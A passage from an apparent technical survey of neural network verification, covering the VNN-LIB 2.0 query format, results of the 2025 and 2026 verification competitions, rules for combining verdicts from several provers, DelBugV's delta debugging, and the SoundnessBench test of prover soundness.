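  (declare-input image float32 [1,3,224,224])
  (declare-input facts float32 [1,10])
  (declare-output box int16 [1,4])
  (declare-output scores float32 [1,1000]))
```

Assertions can also refer to values inside a network. Adding `(declare-hidden H float32 [1,128] "hidden")` to a declaration names 128 intermediate values `H`. The quoted name must match one in the ONNX file, so a query can break if exporting the network again changes that name.

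### Several networks in one query

To check monotonicity, an engineer has to apply one network to two inputs. Version 2.0 does this with two declarations and the statement `equal-to`:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input Z float32 [1])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= Z[0] 1.0))
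(assert (<= X[0] Z[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The prover looks for two inputs between −1 and 1 where the smaller input produces the larger output. `equal-to` means that both declarations use the same model file.

The `isomorphic-to` statement is for two networks that have the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The prover may be able to transfer some deductions between them, though less directly than between two copies of one network.

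### What a query means

Suppose a query contains network declarations $N$ and assertions $A$, and the engineer supplies the model files $M$. Roy and colleagues define its meaning as

$$\exists X.\; \bigwedge_{a \in A} [\![a]\!]^{\Delta(N, M, X)}$$

$X$ assigns a value to every declared input. $\Delta(N, M, X)$ is the table of all input, hidden and output values from running the networks on $X$, and $[\![a]\!]$ is the truth value of assertion $a$ for that table. The query therefore has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs makes every assertion true.

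The small network from the beginning returns the absolute value of its input. If $X = -0.5$ and $Z = 0$, the outputs are $Y = 0.5$ and $W = 0$. These values satisfy all four assertions in the monotonicity query, so the query has a solution and the verdict on monotonicity is Invalid.

### Exact meaning without a definition of ONNX

The definition above depends on "running the networks", which in turn depends on ONNX. Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining a network theory, a minimal list of what a model format must supply before queries about its models have a meaning:

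- number types and the set of values in each;
- representations of arrays and models, and a way to refer to values inside a model;
- rules for checking types and shapes, and for deciding whether two models have the same structure;
- the mathematical function that a model computes for each output;
- the meaning of comparison and arithmetic for each number type.

VNN-LIB's definitions rely only on this list. If ONNX gains a new number type, someone has to update the network theory for that version of ONNX, but VNN-LIB can stay the same. In principle, PyTorch's model format could be used in place of ONNX.

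VNN-LIB's own part is precise, but the function that an ONNX file computes remains undefined until someone completes a network theory for ONNX, which is a lot of work. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives the example of convolution, a basic operation in image networks. According to the ONNX documentation, the operator takes an input and a filter "and computes the output", but the documentation gives no formula.

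Each version of the ONNX operator set corresponds to its own network theory. The query does not name the operator set, so the prover has to read it from the model file. The same query could mean something slightly different for a network that uses another version, so Roy and colleagues stress that people should record both the ONNX and the VNN-LIB version for every verification task, which they sometimes fail to do. If two networks in a query use different operator sets, the prover should currently report an error. An engineer who compares an old network with its replacement may therefore have to export one of them again.

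### Permission to use real numbers

Many provers treat a network as a function on real numbers, although the deployed network rounds after every operation, and attackers can exploit the difference. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these provers from the standard. They added a type called `real`, which an author uses in place of types such as `float32`:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [10])
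  (declare-output Y real [2]))
```

By choosing `real`, the author allows the prover to ignore rounding and accepts that a Valid verdict may not hold for the deployed network. A query must use `real` throughout or not at all. The version 1.0 query for $\phi_1$ also contains the word `Real`, but version 1.0 offered no alternative. An assessor can tell from a version 2.0 query which arithmetic the author requested, but not whether the prover used `float32` when asked to.

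### The Agda version and the command line

Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, the proof assistant that Vehicle also uses, to check that its definitions are consistent with each other. Such a check can catch slips like one in their paper, where an example names a network `f-copy` although the printed grammar does not allow hyphens in names. The Agda version does not prove that any prover follows the standard, but developers can build such proofs on it.

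The standard also defines a command-line interface for starting provers and finding out what they support. A prover can report, for example, that it accepts only queries about a single network, so its developers can adopt version 2.0 without implementing every feature. The VNN-LIB Solver Database installs each registered prover, runs its `supports` command and records the output. Users can then search for provers that handle, say, polynomial arithmetic and convolution. This information is self-reported and doesn't cover speed or reliability.

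### The two-network comparison in version 2.0

CAISAR's goal `equality_up_to_delta`, which limits the difference between two networks' outputs to 0.125, becomes this query in version 2.0:

```
(declare-network full
  (declare-input X float32 [5])
  (declare-output A float32 [1]))
(declare-network small
  (declare-input Z float32 [5])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
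(assert (== X[0] Z[0]))
; ... the same three lines for elements 1 to 4
(assert (or (> (- A[0] B[0]) 0.125)
            (> (- B[0] A[0]) 0.125)))
```

Each network has its own input, so the author has to set the inputs equal, element by element. The grammar has no absolute value and no "not", so the author also has to negate the requirement by hand and split it into two cases, according to which network has the larger output. If the two networks have the same graph, the author can add `(isomorphic-to full)` to the second declaration.

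No merged file is necessary, and the whole requirement, including the tolerance, is in one document. But the query grows with the input, while the CAISAR goal stays at nine lines. Five elements need 15 assertions about the inputs, and an MNIST picture would need 2,352.

The type rules cause a problem for some quantised networks. If the smaller network takes and returns `float16` numbers, the type checker rejects both the equality between the inputs and the subtraction of the outputs. The specification could declare everything as `real`, but the prover may then ignore rounding during the calculation, which is part of the difference between the two networks. Quantised networks that use integers internally but take and return `float32` numbers avoid this problem.

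A specification can also chain two networks by setting the input of one equal to the output of the other. The standard requires this equality to hold exactly, so a prover that rounds slightly differently from the reference software could return a counterexample that violates it in the last digit. CAISAR's merged network avoids this problem because the intermediate value is never a separate input.

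### What still needs a higher-level language

Version 2.0 covers the comparison of networks, but leaves out most of what makes a CAISAR or Vehicle specification readable:

| Need | In VNN-LIB 2.0 | In the platforms |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about every example in a dataset | the author writes out the numbers for each example | both read the data from a file |
| Reusable definitions | none | named functions and predicates |
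| Physical units | conversion arithmetic, repeated wherever it applies | a named conversion function |
| Function contracts | none; the author negates the requirement by hand | `requires` and `ensures` in CAISAR |
| Support vector machines | only after conversion to ONNX | CAISAR applies them like networks |

Datasets are probably the biggest gap, because robustness claims usually concern regions around known examples. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, training datasets often contain thousands to hundreds of millions of examples, too many to write into a specification.

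For physical units, version 2.0 offers a partial solution. The author of the $\phi_1$ query can keep the original threshold of 1500 by writing the conversion into the assertion:

```
(assert (> (+ (* 373.94992 Y[0]) 7.51888) 1500.0))
```

A reviewer can now see the threshold and both constants. But the specification writer must repeat such arithmetic for every physical quantity, with no names to explain the numbers, and the prover must support it. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the features version 1.0 lacked, although Roy and colleagues say the operations themselves are not new.

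Version 2.0 also has no variables apart from the values in the networks. In the earlier example, where an engineer wants to apply $f$ to $a_0 + a_1$ and $a_0 - a_1$, someone still has to rewrite the conditions in terms of the network's inputs. A file cannot record that several queries together establish one property, whereas Vehicle's verification cache does.

### Uptake in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 used version 2.0 benchmarks, as Roy and colleagues had expected. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions. The extended track, for benchmarks with less support among participants, had six, and four of those came only in version 2.0. These four contained 200 of the competition's 3,618 problems.

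According to Ladner and colleagues, the provers handled most of the version 2.0 benchmarks and fell back on version 1.0 when they met an unknown construct. Results from the regular track therefore do not show how well a prover supports the new format. The four benchmarks without a version 1.0 file are a better test. Six of the 13 provers solved at least one of their problems:

| Problems solved, out of 50 | Cruise control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Smart turn |
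|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 49 | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 49 | 40 | 50 | – |
| CORA | – | 32 | 47 | – |
| NNV | 19 | – | 50 | – |
| n2v | 39 | – | – | – |

A dash means that the prover solved none of the problems or did not enter. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new prover, in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT's developers credit their success to its enclosing shapes, which track relations between different inputs and networks. Plain intervals would lose the information that two networks receive the same input.

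The results on isomorphic ACAS Xu are the most encouraging. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the benchmark, but its name suggests comparisons between networks with the same graph. α,β-CROWN returned Valid for 46 problems and PyRAT for 40, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds, but every prover timed out on CAISAR's merged version of `equality_up_to_delta`. These results show that provers can settle some queries of this kind, but not that the new format made the problems easier, because the networks and probably the properties differ between the two tests.

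Every monotonicity verdict was Invalid, so the scores show only that the provers could find violating pairs of inputs, not that they could prove a network monotonic. Every smart turn verdict was also Invalid. On cruise control, α,β-CROWN solved every problem and found 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. At least one problem must therefore have received contradictory verdicts, yet the competition penalised none of the three, presumably because it allows for rounding.

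Not all other tools fully support version 2.0. SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling, accepts only version 1.0. Agate, a new prover by DNNV's developer David Shriver, reads version 2.0, but at the time of the competition its parser did not accept strict inequalities. Incompatible variants can persist even with a formal grammar if developers write their own parsers. To discourage this, the VNN-LIB team offers ready-made parsers. Daggitt (2025) reported in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* that these ran 2 to 1,000 times as fast as the parsers in some existing provers. The VNN-LIB Python package can also convert queries into the form used in earlier competitions, which should make it easier to adapt an older prover.

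It is less clear whether platforms have adopted version 2.0, since neither CAISAR's nor Vehicle's developers appear to have announced that their platform writes it. Marabou, the only prover that Vehicle can run itself, did not enter the 2026 competition. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 and its standard command line in 2027, which will put more pressure on prover developers to support both.

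### A smaller role for platforms, or a firmer target

The new format arguably makes platforms less necessary. An engineer who wants to compare two networks, and is comfortable working with their raw inputs and outputs, no longer needs CAISAR to merge them. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, two of the provers that CAISAR runs, can take a query about both networks directly. The solver database also helps engineers choose a prover.

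Roy and colleagues designed the format for higher-level tools to generate, and they thank several of CAISAR's developers for their help. A specification about a single picture can take 2,352 assertions, which few engineers would want to write by hand. Because the format is defined, it is also possible to prove that a platform translates into it correctly, except where the proof depends on ONNX, which still lacks such a definition. Vehicle could benefit most from the standard command line, because its developers would need to support only one interface to reach every prover that follows the standard. That would answer the criticism that Vehicle depends on Marabou.

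The case for a firmer target is stronger, because the format still lacks the datasets, definitions and contracts that engineers use platforms for. Most of those benefits won't arrive until the platforms write their specifications in version 2.0. CAISAR will also need graph editing for some time, since a prover can follow the standard and still accept only one network. If CAISAR supported both routes, it could send the same property to one prover as two networks and to another as a merged network, and contradictory verdicts would reveal a mistake in the merging or in one of the provers.

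## How verdicts from several provers are combined

A platform that sends one property to several provers gets back a set of verdicts, which it or its user has to turn into one answer. This involves two operations: combining verdicts on different parts of the property, called subgoals, and combining different provers' verdicts on the same subgoal. The eight queries that CAISAR generated from two rows of data are an example of subgoals. Seven Valid verdicts and one Invalid on eight different subgoals are consistent, and the property fails. If the same verdicts come from eight provers working on one subgoal, at least one prover is wrong.

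### Combining the subgoals of a property

When a platform splits a property into subgoals, the property is Valid only if every subgoal is Valid. A confirmed counterexample to any subgoal refutes the whole property, so the platform can stop there. If no subgoal fails but at least one stays open, the property is undecided, even if the provers have settled 899 queries out of 900. (The rule is reversed for a property that only claims that some input exists, because one solution is then enough.)

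Each subgoal needs only one Valid verdict from a sound prover, so different provers can prove different subgoals. For the small absolute-value network from the beginning, a platform could send each half of the input range to a different prover, and a Valid verdict on each half would prove the property.

The conclusion then depends on every prover that settled a subgoal, and the risk of error grows with the number of subgoals. If each Valid verdict had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, a property with 900 subgoals would have a 59% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. This figure is only an illustration, because a bug tends to affect many similar queries at once, so real errors are not independent.

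### Combining several provers on one subgoal

The meaning of the verdicts largely determines the rule for this case:

| Verdicts on one subgoal | Combined verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one Valid; the rest are Unknown, timeout or crash | Valid |
| At least one Invalid whose counterexample passes a check on the real network | Invalid, whatever the other provers answered |
| At least one Valid, and one or more Invalid, but every counterexample fails the check | Valid for now; the provers that answered Invalid need investigating |
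| One or more Invalid, no Valid, and every counterexample fails the check | Undecided |
| Only Unknown, timeout or crash | Undecided |

A timeout, an Unknown and a crash call for different responses. More time may resolve a timeout. An Unknown may disappear if the user splits the input range or chooses a more precise method. A crash often means that the prover cannot read the file, so more time won't help.

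The table treats Valid and Invalid differently because only an Invalid verdict comes with a counterexample to test. The test, called replay, checks that the counterexample meets the property's assumptions, runs the network on it, and checks that the output violates the requirement. Replay does not rely on the prover, and one run of a network usually takes a fraction of a second.

If a counterexample fails on replay, the prover's Invalid verdict is unsupported, but the property may still be false for some other input. Rounding can also decide the result of the replay when an output lies almost exactly on the property's limit.

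### How DelBugV finds the faulty prover

*DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) uses replay to debug provers. If two provers contradict each other, one of them must have supplied a counterexample, and DelBugV runs the network on it. If the violation is real, the prover that answered Valid is faulty; otherwise, the prover that answered Invalid is. The other prover then serves as the reference, which Elsaleh and Katz call the oracle.

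Even when the faulty prover is known, its bug is hard to find using a network with thousands of neurons. DelBugV therefore looks for a much smaller network that triggers the same error, a technique called delta debugging. It tries one simplification at a time and reruns both provers. It keeps the smaller network if the faulty prover still returns a bad counterexample, or if the two provers still contradict each other. If either prover times out or crashes without such evidence, DelBugV drops that simplification and tries another.

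One type of simplification removes a layer of Relu units. Elsaleh and Katz illustrate it with a network of eight neurons, including the input and the output. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the values after the first hidden layer, the output is

$$y = 0.25\max(0,\,0.8h_1 - h_2 - 2h_3 + 8) + 2\max(0,\,0.5h_2 + 2) + 0.5\max(0,\,2h_1 + 0.5h_2 - h_3)$$

For the input $x = 5$, the hidden values are 0, 0 and 2, so the three expressions inside the maxima are 4, 2 and −2. DelBugV keeps the two positive expressions without their Relu and replaces the negative one with zero. The rest is plain arithmetic, which collapses into a single layer:

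$$y = 0.2h_1 + 0.75h_2 - 0.5h_3 + 6$$

The new network has five neurons and still returns 5 for $x = 5$. It is not equivalent to the original, since for $x = 0$ the original returns 11 and the smaller network returns 4.5. This is acceptable because DelBugV only has to preserve the prover's error, and matching the original output on the counterexample makes that more likely.

Elsaleh and Katz tested DelBugV on queries from the 2021 competition where pairs of provers had disagreed. The provers were Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum. DelBugV shrank the networks by 96.8% on average and by up to 99%. A similar reduction would leave about ten of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network, few enough to work through by hand.

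After a simplification, the oracle could start to make a mistake while the faulty prover starts to answer correctly. The two would still disagree, so DelBugV would continue with a network that exposes a bug in the oracle instead of the faulty prover. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely because each step changes the network only locally. They suggest using several oracles and requiring them to agree. If the faulty prover returns bad counterexamples, DelBugV doesn't need an oracle, because replaying the counterexamples exposes the error at every step.

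### What CAISAR does with several verdicts

CAISAR could already run several provers on the same task in 2022 and summarise which had succeeded and which had failed. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call this "answer composition". The summary shows the user that two provers disagree, but not which is right. Neither the 2022 nor the 2025 paper describes a rule for contradictory verdicts. They also don't describe automatic replay of counterexamples, which DNNV has. Why3 can save proof sessions, which record the provers tried on each goal and their answers, but neither paper describes using these to compare verdicts.

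In 2022, the developers wanted to go further and have provers refine each other's intermediate results, as some existing tools did by using an exact optimisation solver to tighten the bounds from abstract interpretation. A platform could call an analysis repeatedly with tighter bounds until the answer was precise enough. It could also use AIMOS's image transformations to divide the input space among provers. Girard-Satabin and colleagues called automatic subgoal generation and refinement by several analyses promising research, and the 2025 paper does not report that either has been built.

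The planned heuristics would recommend a prover by matching a new problem to past ones by property, model and activation functions. This would save time but would not resolve contradictions between provers, and it could hide them if users ran only the recommended prover.

### Ten ACAS Xu properties and four interfaces

Alberti and colleagues ran the best public test of several provers under CAISAR. They checked each of the ten ACAS Xu properties on one network, and gave Marabou, maraboupy, PyRAT and nnenum two versions of every property, one with normalised values and one in physical units.

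Each cell in the table gives the verdict and time for the normalised version, then for the version in physical units. Times are in seconds, averaged over three runs.

| | Marabou | maraboupy | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_1$ | crash 3 → crash 3 | Valid 5 → timeout 243 | Valid 8 → Valid 11 | Valid 4 → Valid 4 |
| $\phi_2$ | Valid 37 → crash 3 | Valid 26 → timeout 243 | Valid 19 → Valid 38 | Valid 4 → crash 6 |
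| $\phi_3$ | timeout 243 → crash 5 | timeout 243 → timeout 243 | timeout 246 → timeout 246 | Valid 4 → Valid 4 |
| $\phi_4$ | Valid 44 → crash 5 | Valid 36 → **Invalid 4** | Valid 25 → timeout 246 | Valid 4 → Valid 4 |
| $\phi_5$ | Valid 102 → crash 5 | Valid 93 → **Invalid 5** | timeout 246 → timeout 246 | Valid 4 → Valid 5 |
| $\phi_6$ | Valid 558 → crash 5 | Valid 566 → timeout 1925 | Valid 156 → timeout 426 | Valid 7 → crash 13 |
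| $\phi_7$ | timeout 485 → crash 5 | timeout 484 → timeout 484 | timeout 246 → timeout 246 | Invalid 119 → crash 4 |
| $\phi_8$ | Invalid 485 → crash 5 | Invalid 8 → timeout 248 | timeout 246 → timeout 246 | Invalid 4 → Invalid 4 |
| $\phi_9$ | Valid 182 → crash 5 | Valid 222 → **Invalid 5** | Valid 61 → timeout 246 | Valid 6 → Valid 9 |
| $\phi_{10}$ | Valid 83 → crash 3 | **Invalid 151** → **Invalid 245** | Valid 13 → timeout 246 | Valid 4 → Valid 5 |

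Verdicts in bold are those that another prover contradicted by returning Valid. Marabou's Invalid verdict on $\phi_8$ is doubtful because it took 485 seconds, the same time as Marabou's timeout on $\phi_7$.

On the normalised properties, the four interfaces returned Valid or Invalid in 31 of 40 cases, including the doubtful one. nnenum settled all ten properties. When the properties were expressed in physical units, the number of conclusive verdicts fell to 13. Marabou, which does not support `Concat`, crashed every time. PyRAT never changed a verdict, but it timed out on $\phi_4$, $\phi_6$, $\phi_9$ and $\phi_{10}$, all of which it had proved in normalised form. maraboupy timed out on four properties it had previously settled. nnenum crashed on three properties, and Alberti and colleagues attribute these crashes to a known bug in nnenum's ONNX parser.

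Running several provers helped with $\phi_2$ in physical units, because nnenum crashed but PyRAT proved the property in 38 seconds. No prover settled $\phi_6$ or $\phi_7$ in physical units.

The contradictions all involve maraboupy. It proved $\phi_4$, $\phi_5$ and $\phi_9$ with normalised values in 36, 93 and 222 seconds, but reported counterexamples to them in physical units after only 4 or 5 seconds. The change of units should not affect whether a property holds. All four of maraboupy's verdicts in physical units contradict nnenum's. nnenum proved $\phi_4$, $\phi_5$ and $\phi_9$ from the same specifications, so the error is probably in maraboupy or in the part of the translation written for it.

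Even on the normalised version of $\phi_{10}$, Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum all returned Valid, while maraboupy returned Invalid. CAISAR's conversion to physical units cannot be the cause of this disagreement. maraboupy also warned of lost floating-point accuracy during these runs, which would fit the mismatch between double and single precision that Alberti and colleagues suspect. They later found an inconsistency between Marabou and maraboupy and reported it to the developers.

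The paper doesn't report replaying any of maraboupy's counterexamples. Doing so would test both the verdicts and the paper's explanation for them. If rounding is to blame, the network's scores on the counterexamples should be very close to the limit. A counterexample with scores far from the limit would suggest a different bug, such as a wrong value in the query.

The times in the table also depend on how the provers were set up. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, according to Ladner and colleagues. Those problems cover the same ten properties, yet under CAISAR PyRAT timed out on four of the properties, even with normalised values and more time. The competition version ran on a graphics processor with settings chosen by its developers. CAISAR supplies a default configuration for each prover and lets users add other configurations,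 so trying different settings for one prover may be as worthwhile as adding a new prover.

### Majority vote, first answer and replay

The five contradictions in this experiment make it possible to compare simple ways of choosing a verdict:

| Property | Valid | Invalid | Majority vote | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_{10}$, normalised | nnenum (4 s), PyRAT (13 s), Marabou (83 s) | maraboupy (151 s) | Valid | Valid |
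| $\phi_4$, physical units | nnenum (4 s) | maraboupy (4 s) | tie | too close to tell |
| $\phi_5$, physical units | nnenum (5 s) | maraboupy (5 s) | tie | too close to tell |
| $\phi_9$, physical units | nnenum (9 s) | maraboupy (5 s) | tie | Invalid |
| $\phi_{10}$, physical units | nnenum (5 s) | maraboupy (245 s) | tie | Valid |

A majority vote settles only one of the five. Even that three-to-one majority is weaker than it looks, because Marabou and maraboupy are two interfaces to the same prover and should not count as separate votes. Voting is also wrong in principle, because a single genuine counterexample refutes a property no matter how many provers answered Valid.

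Taking the first answer is the fastest method, since the platform can run all the provers at once and stop the others as soon as one finishes. But the verdict then depends on which prover is fastest. The result for $\phi_9$ would be wrong, assuming nnenum is right, and the results for $\phi_4$ and $\phi_5$ could change from one run to the next. Stopping early also hides disagreements. On the normalised version of $\phi_{10}$, nnenum's answer would have ended the run 147 seconds before maraboupy returned a conflicting one, and the bug would have gone unnoticed.

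With replay, the platform runs the network once on each of maraboupy's five counterexamples. If the run confirms a violation, the property is Invalid and nnenum has a serious fault. If it doesn't, nnenum's Valid is the only remaining verdict on the four properties in physical units.

If the first answer is Invalid and replay confirms its counterexample, the engineer can stop. If the first answer is Valid, it makes sense to let the other provers run for a while, because one of them might still find a counterexample that overturns it. Most of the computing time spent on using several provers therefore goes to properties that seem to hold.

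### How much a second prover adds

The competition results give a rough idea of what a portfolio, a set of provers used together, can achieve. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 regular track, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%. Ladner and colleagues list how many Valid and Invalid verdicts each prover got right on each benchmark. These counts give a minimum for how many verdicts a second prover would add.

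By this measure, the most useful prover to combine with α,β-CROWN is ACT, from the University of New South Wales, which finished tenth out of 13. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, ACT returned Valid for all 200 problems and α,β-CROWN for 123. ACT so adds at least 77 verdicts, for a total of at least 3,241, or 96%. Vibecheck, which finished second overall, is guaranteed to add only one. On every other benchmark in the regular track, no prover's count of Valid or Invalid verdicts exceeded α,β-CROWN's by more than one.

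The true gains may be larger, because two provers that solved the same number of problems may have solved different ones. Even so, the example shows that a highly ranked prover is not necessarily a good addition. A specialised prover that does badly overall can add more than a strong one that solves the same problems as the winner.

Vibecheck is a better choice than ACT for an engineer who wants a second opinion on α,β-CROWN's verdicts. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, so it must have answered at least 2,899 of those that α,β-CROWN settled. ACT settled only 1,558. The 77 verdicts that ACT adds are also the hardest to trust, because each is a Valid that α,β-CROWN did not confirm, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. ACT compares its bounds with sample runs of the network, but this can only reveal errors, not rule them out.

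### How the competition settles contradictions

The competition organisers also have to decide between contradictory verdicts, usually without knowing the correct answer. They place the burden of proof on the prover that answers Invalid, which must supply a working counterexample. Provers gain 10 points for a correct verdict, lose 150 for a wrong one and score nothing for Unknown, a timeout or a crash. Guessing therefore raises a prover's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16.

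For example, on one ACAS Xu problem from 2026, seven provers found valid counterexamples in 0.35 to 76 seconds, and four gave no answer. The organisers penalised the other two, nnenum and Agate.

The organisers of the 2025 neural network verification competition ignored the outputs that provers listed with their counterexamples and recalculated them with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX networks. They found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two sets of results. The official ranking required an exact violation, and the alternative allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

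This tiny change raised the number of penalised answers in the regular track from 62 to 495. The tolerance made more counterexamples count as genuine, so more Valid verdicts became errors. One prover, SobolBox, accounted for 382 of the 433 extra penalties, all of them on safeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers.

The two sets of results also suggest that, on at least 421 of the 2,699 problems in the regular track, the official scoring gave points for contradictory answers, Valid from one prover and Invalid from another. All but 39 of these cases involved SobolBox on safeNLP. The organisers apparently accepted some counterexamples as good enough to earn points but not to refute another prover.

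A benchmark of 200 problems based on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, shows how much this can matter. NNV answered Valid for 190 problems, and α,β-CROWN earned points for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so the two must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. Under the official rule, NNV received no penalty and won the benchmark with 1,900 points. With the tolerance, it had 19 wrong answers and came last with −1,140 points.

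NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues do not list which benchmarks used this method, but it could explain why NNV returned so many Valid verdicts on large image networks. A probabilistic Valid verdict does not rule out a counterexample, so it cannot settle a subgoal as a proof would. A platform should therefore record the method as well as the verdict.

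**The 2026 competition.** The organisers introduced a more precise rule. They checked every counterexample with fixed versions of the software and stopped allowing any tolerance on the input, because a slightly larger input range is a different problem. For the output, they distinguished three cases:

| Result of replay | Prover that answered Invalid | Provers that answered Valid |
|---|---|---|
| The output violates the property exactly | 10 points | −150 points |
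| The output violates it only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed | 10 points | no penalty |
| The input breaks an assumption, or the output does not violate the property even with the tolerance | −150 points | no penalty |

The rule in the middle row is designed to let contradictory verdicts both earn points, which probably explains why nobody lost points for the contradiction on the cruise control benchmark. This is reasonable for a competition, since neither prover has clearly made a mistake. An engineer assessing a safety property needs a stricter approach, because if a counterexample is that close to the limit, the deployed network may violate the property on some hardware. It would be safer to treat the property as unproved or to verify it again with a small safety margin.

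The organisers penalised 1,135 answers in the regular track in 2026:

| Prover | Penalised answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five provers, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had no penalties. The figures don't give the number of contradictions, because a prover also loses points for an Invalid verdict without a working counterexample, even if no other prover disagrees.

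This is probably what happened to Agate. On a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft equipment, other provers found 45 properties that hold and 17 that fail. Agate received exactly 17 penalties and no points. Had it answered Valid every time, it would have earned points for the other 45. This suggests that Agate detected the violations but did not supply counterexamples that the organisers could accept. On other benchmarks, it received more penalties than there could have been violations, so some of its alarms must have been false. A platform that only counted Agate's Invalid verdicts could not distinguish real violations from false alarms, but replay would at least reject the false alarms.

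## Why provers that agree can still be wrong

When every prover answers Valid, there is no counterexample to replay, so the engineer has to judge how far to trust the agreement. That depends on what the provers have in common.

Many provers share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which finished first and fourth in the 2026 competition, calculate bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, as does SuperSimple. Six of the 13 entrants can call Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, according to descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected. Others share developers. One group at Vanderbilt University wrote both NNV and n2v, and one at Stony Brook maintains both nnenum and Vibecheck. Bright, from the University of Kent, uses the same published bounding methods as α,β-CROWN but has its own code, so it would repeat a mistake in the mathematics but probably not a programming error.

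A platform adds another common element, because every prover receives a query that the same program translated from the same specification.

### What a shared fault does to the error rate

Suppose that two provers each return a false Valid on 1% of false properties. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of those properties. Now suppose that the platform's translation also has a fault that turns 0.5% of false properties into queries with no solution. Both provers then correctly answer Valid to the wrong question, and the joint error rate becomes

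$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.0051$$

or about 0.51%. For 100,000 false properties, the expected numbers of false Valid verdicts are:

| Provers that must all answer Valid | Independent errors only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 1,495 |
| Two | 10 | 510 |
| Three | 0.1 | 500 |

A second prover removes 99% of the errors without the shared fault, but only about two thirds with it. A third prover then removes almost none of the rest, so an hour spent checking the translation is more useful than adding another prover.

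These rates are invented, and they apply only to false properties. If nine in ten properties hold and the provers prove all of them, the roughly 900,500 Valid verdicts include the 510 errors, or about one wrong verdict in 1,770. The absolute risk may be small, but running more provers will not reduce it much further.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

The competition mostly checks provers against each other, so a false Valid goes unnoticed unless another prover finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou answered Valid on every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other entrant could refute any of those answers. They later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

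Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test that does not need a second prover. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs, so they knew in advance that certain robustness properties were false. They had to make those inputs hard to find, because many provers begin with a quick attack that searches for counterexamples and stop without attempting a proof if it succeeds.

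The training therefore had to make the wrong class win by only a small margin at each planted point and make the network withstand attacks everywhere else. These aims conflict. Training against a new attack also tended to undo resistance to earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept the attack points from up to 300 recent rounds and trained on all of them. They then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, and discarded every property for which an attack succeeded. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 stayed hidden. In one network, where each input could change by 0.5, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 from inputs that the network classified correctly.

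Any Valid verdict on these 206 properties is wrong. Three provers returned some:

| Prover | Type of network | False Valid verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
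| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh activation | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned a false Valid on the same ten problems when they split on neurons, so an engineer who used one to confirm the other would have seen them agree on the wrong answers.

The cause was in the auto_LiRPA library. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean, and its settings include the window's size and the step to the next window. The library treated the two as equal and returned wrong bounds without warning when they were not. Its developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues shared the test cases, and both provers incorporated the fix. For Marabou, the developers suspected the link to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but nobody has established the cause.

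PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no false Valid, although neither could read the transformers. On the average pooling and tanh networks, neither prover returned Valid for any property, including the ordinary ones that Zhou and colleagues had mixed in, so the lack of false Valids there is weak evidence that the provers are sound.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how large a fault must be for the benchmark to reveal it. They sabotaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input range and the intermediate bounds, which makes false proofs easier. On four networks, they had to shrink them by 26% to 50% before a false Valid appeared. A bug that made every bound 20% too narrow would have gone undetected on all four. SoundnessBench can therefore prove that a prover is faulty, but a prover that passes may still have serious errors.

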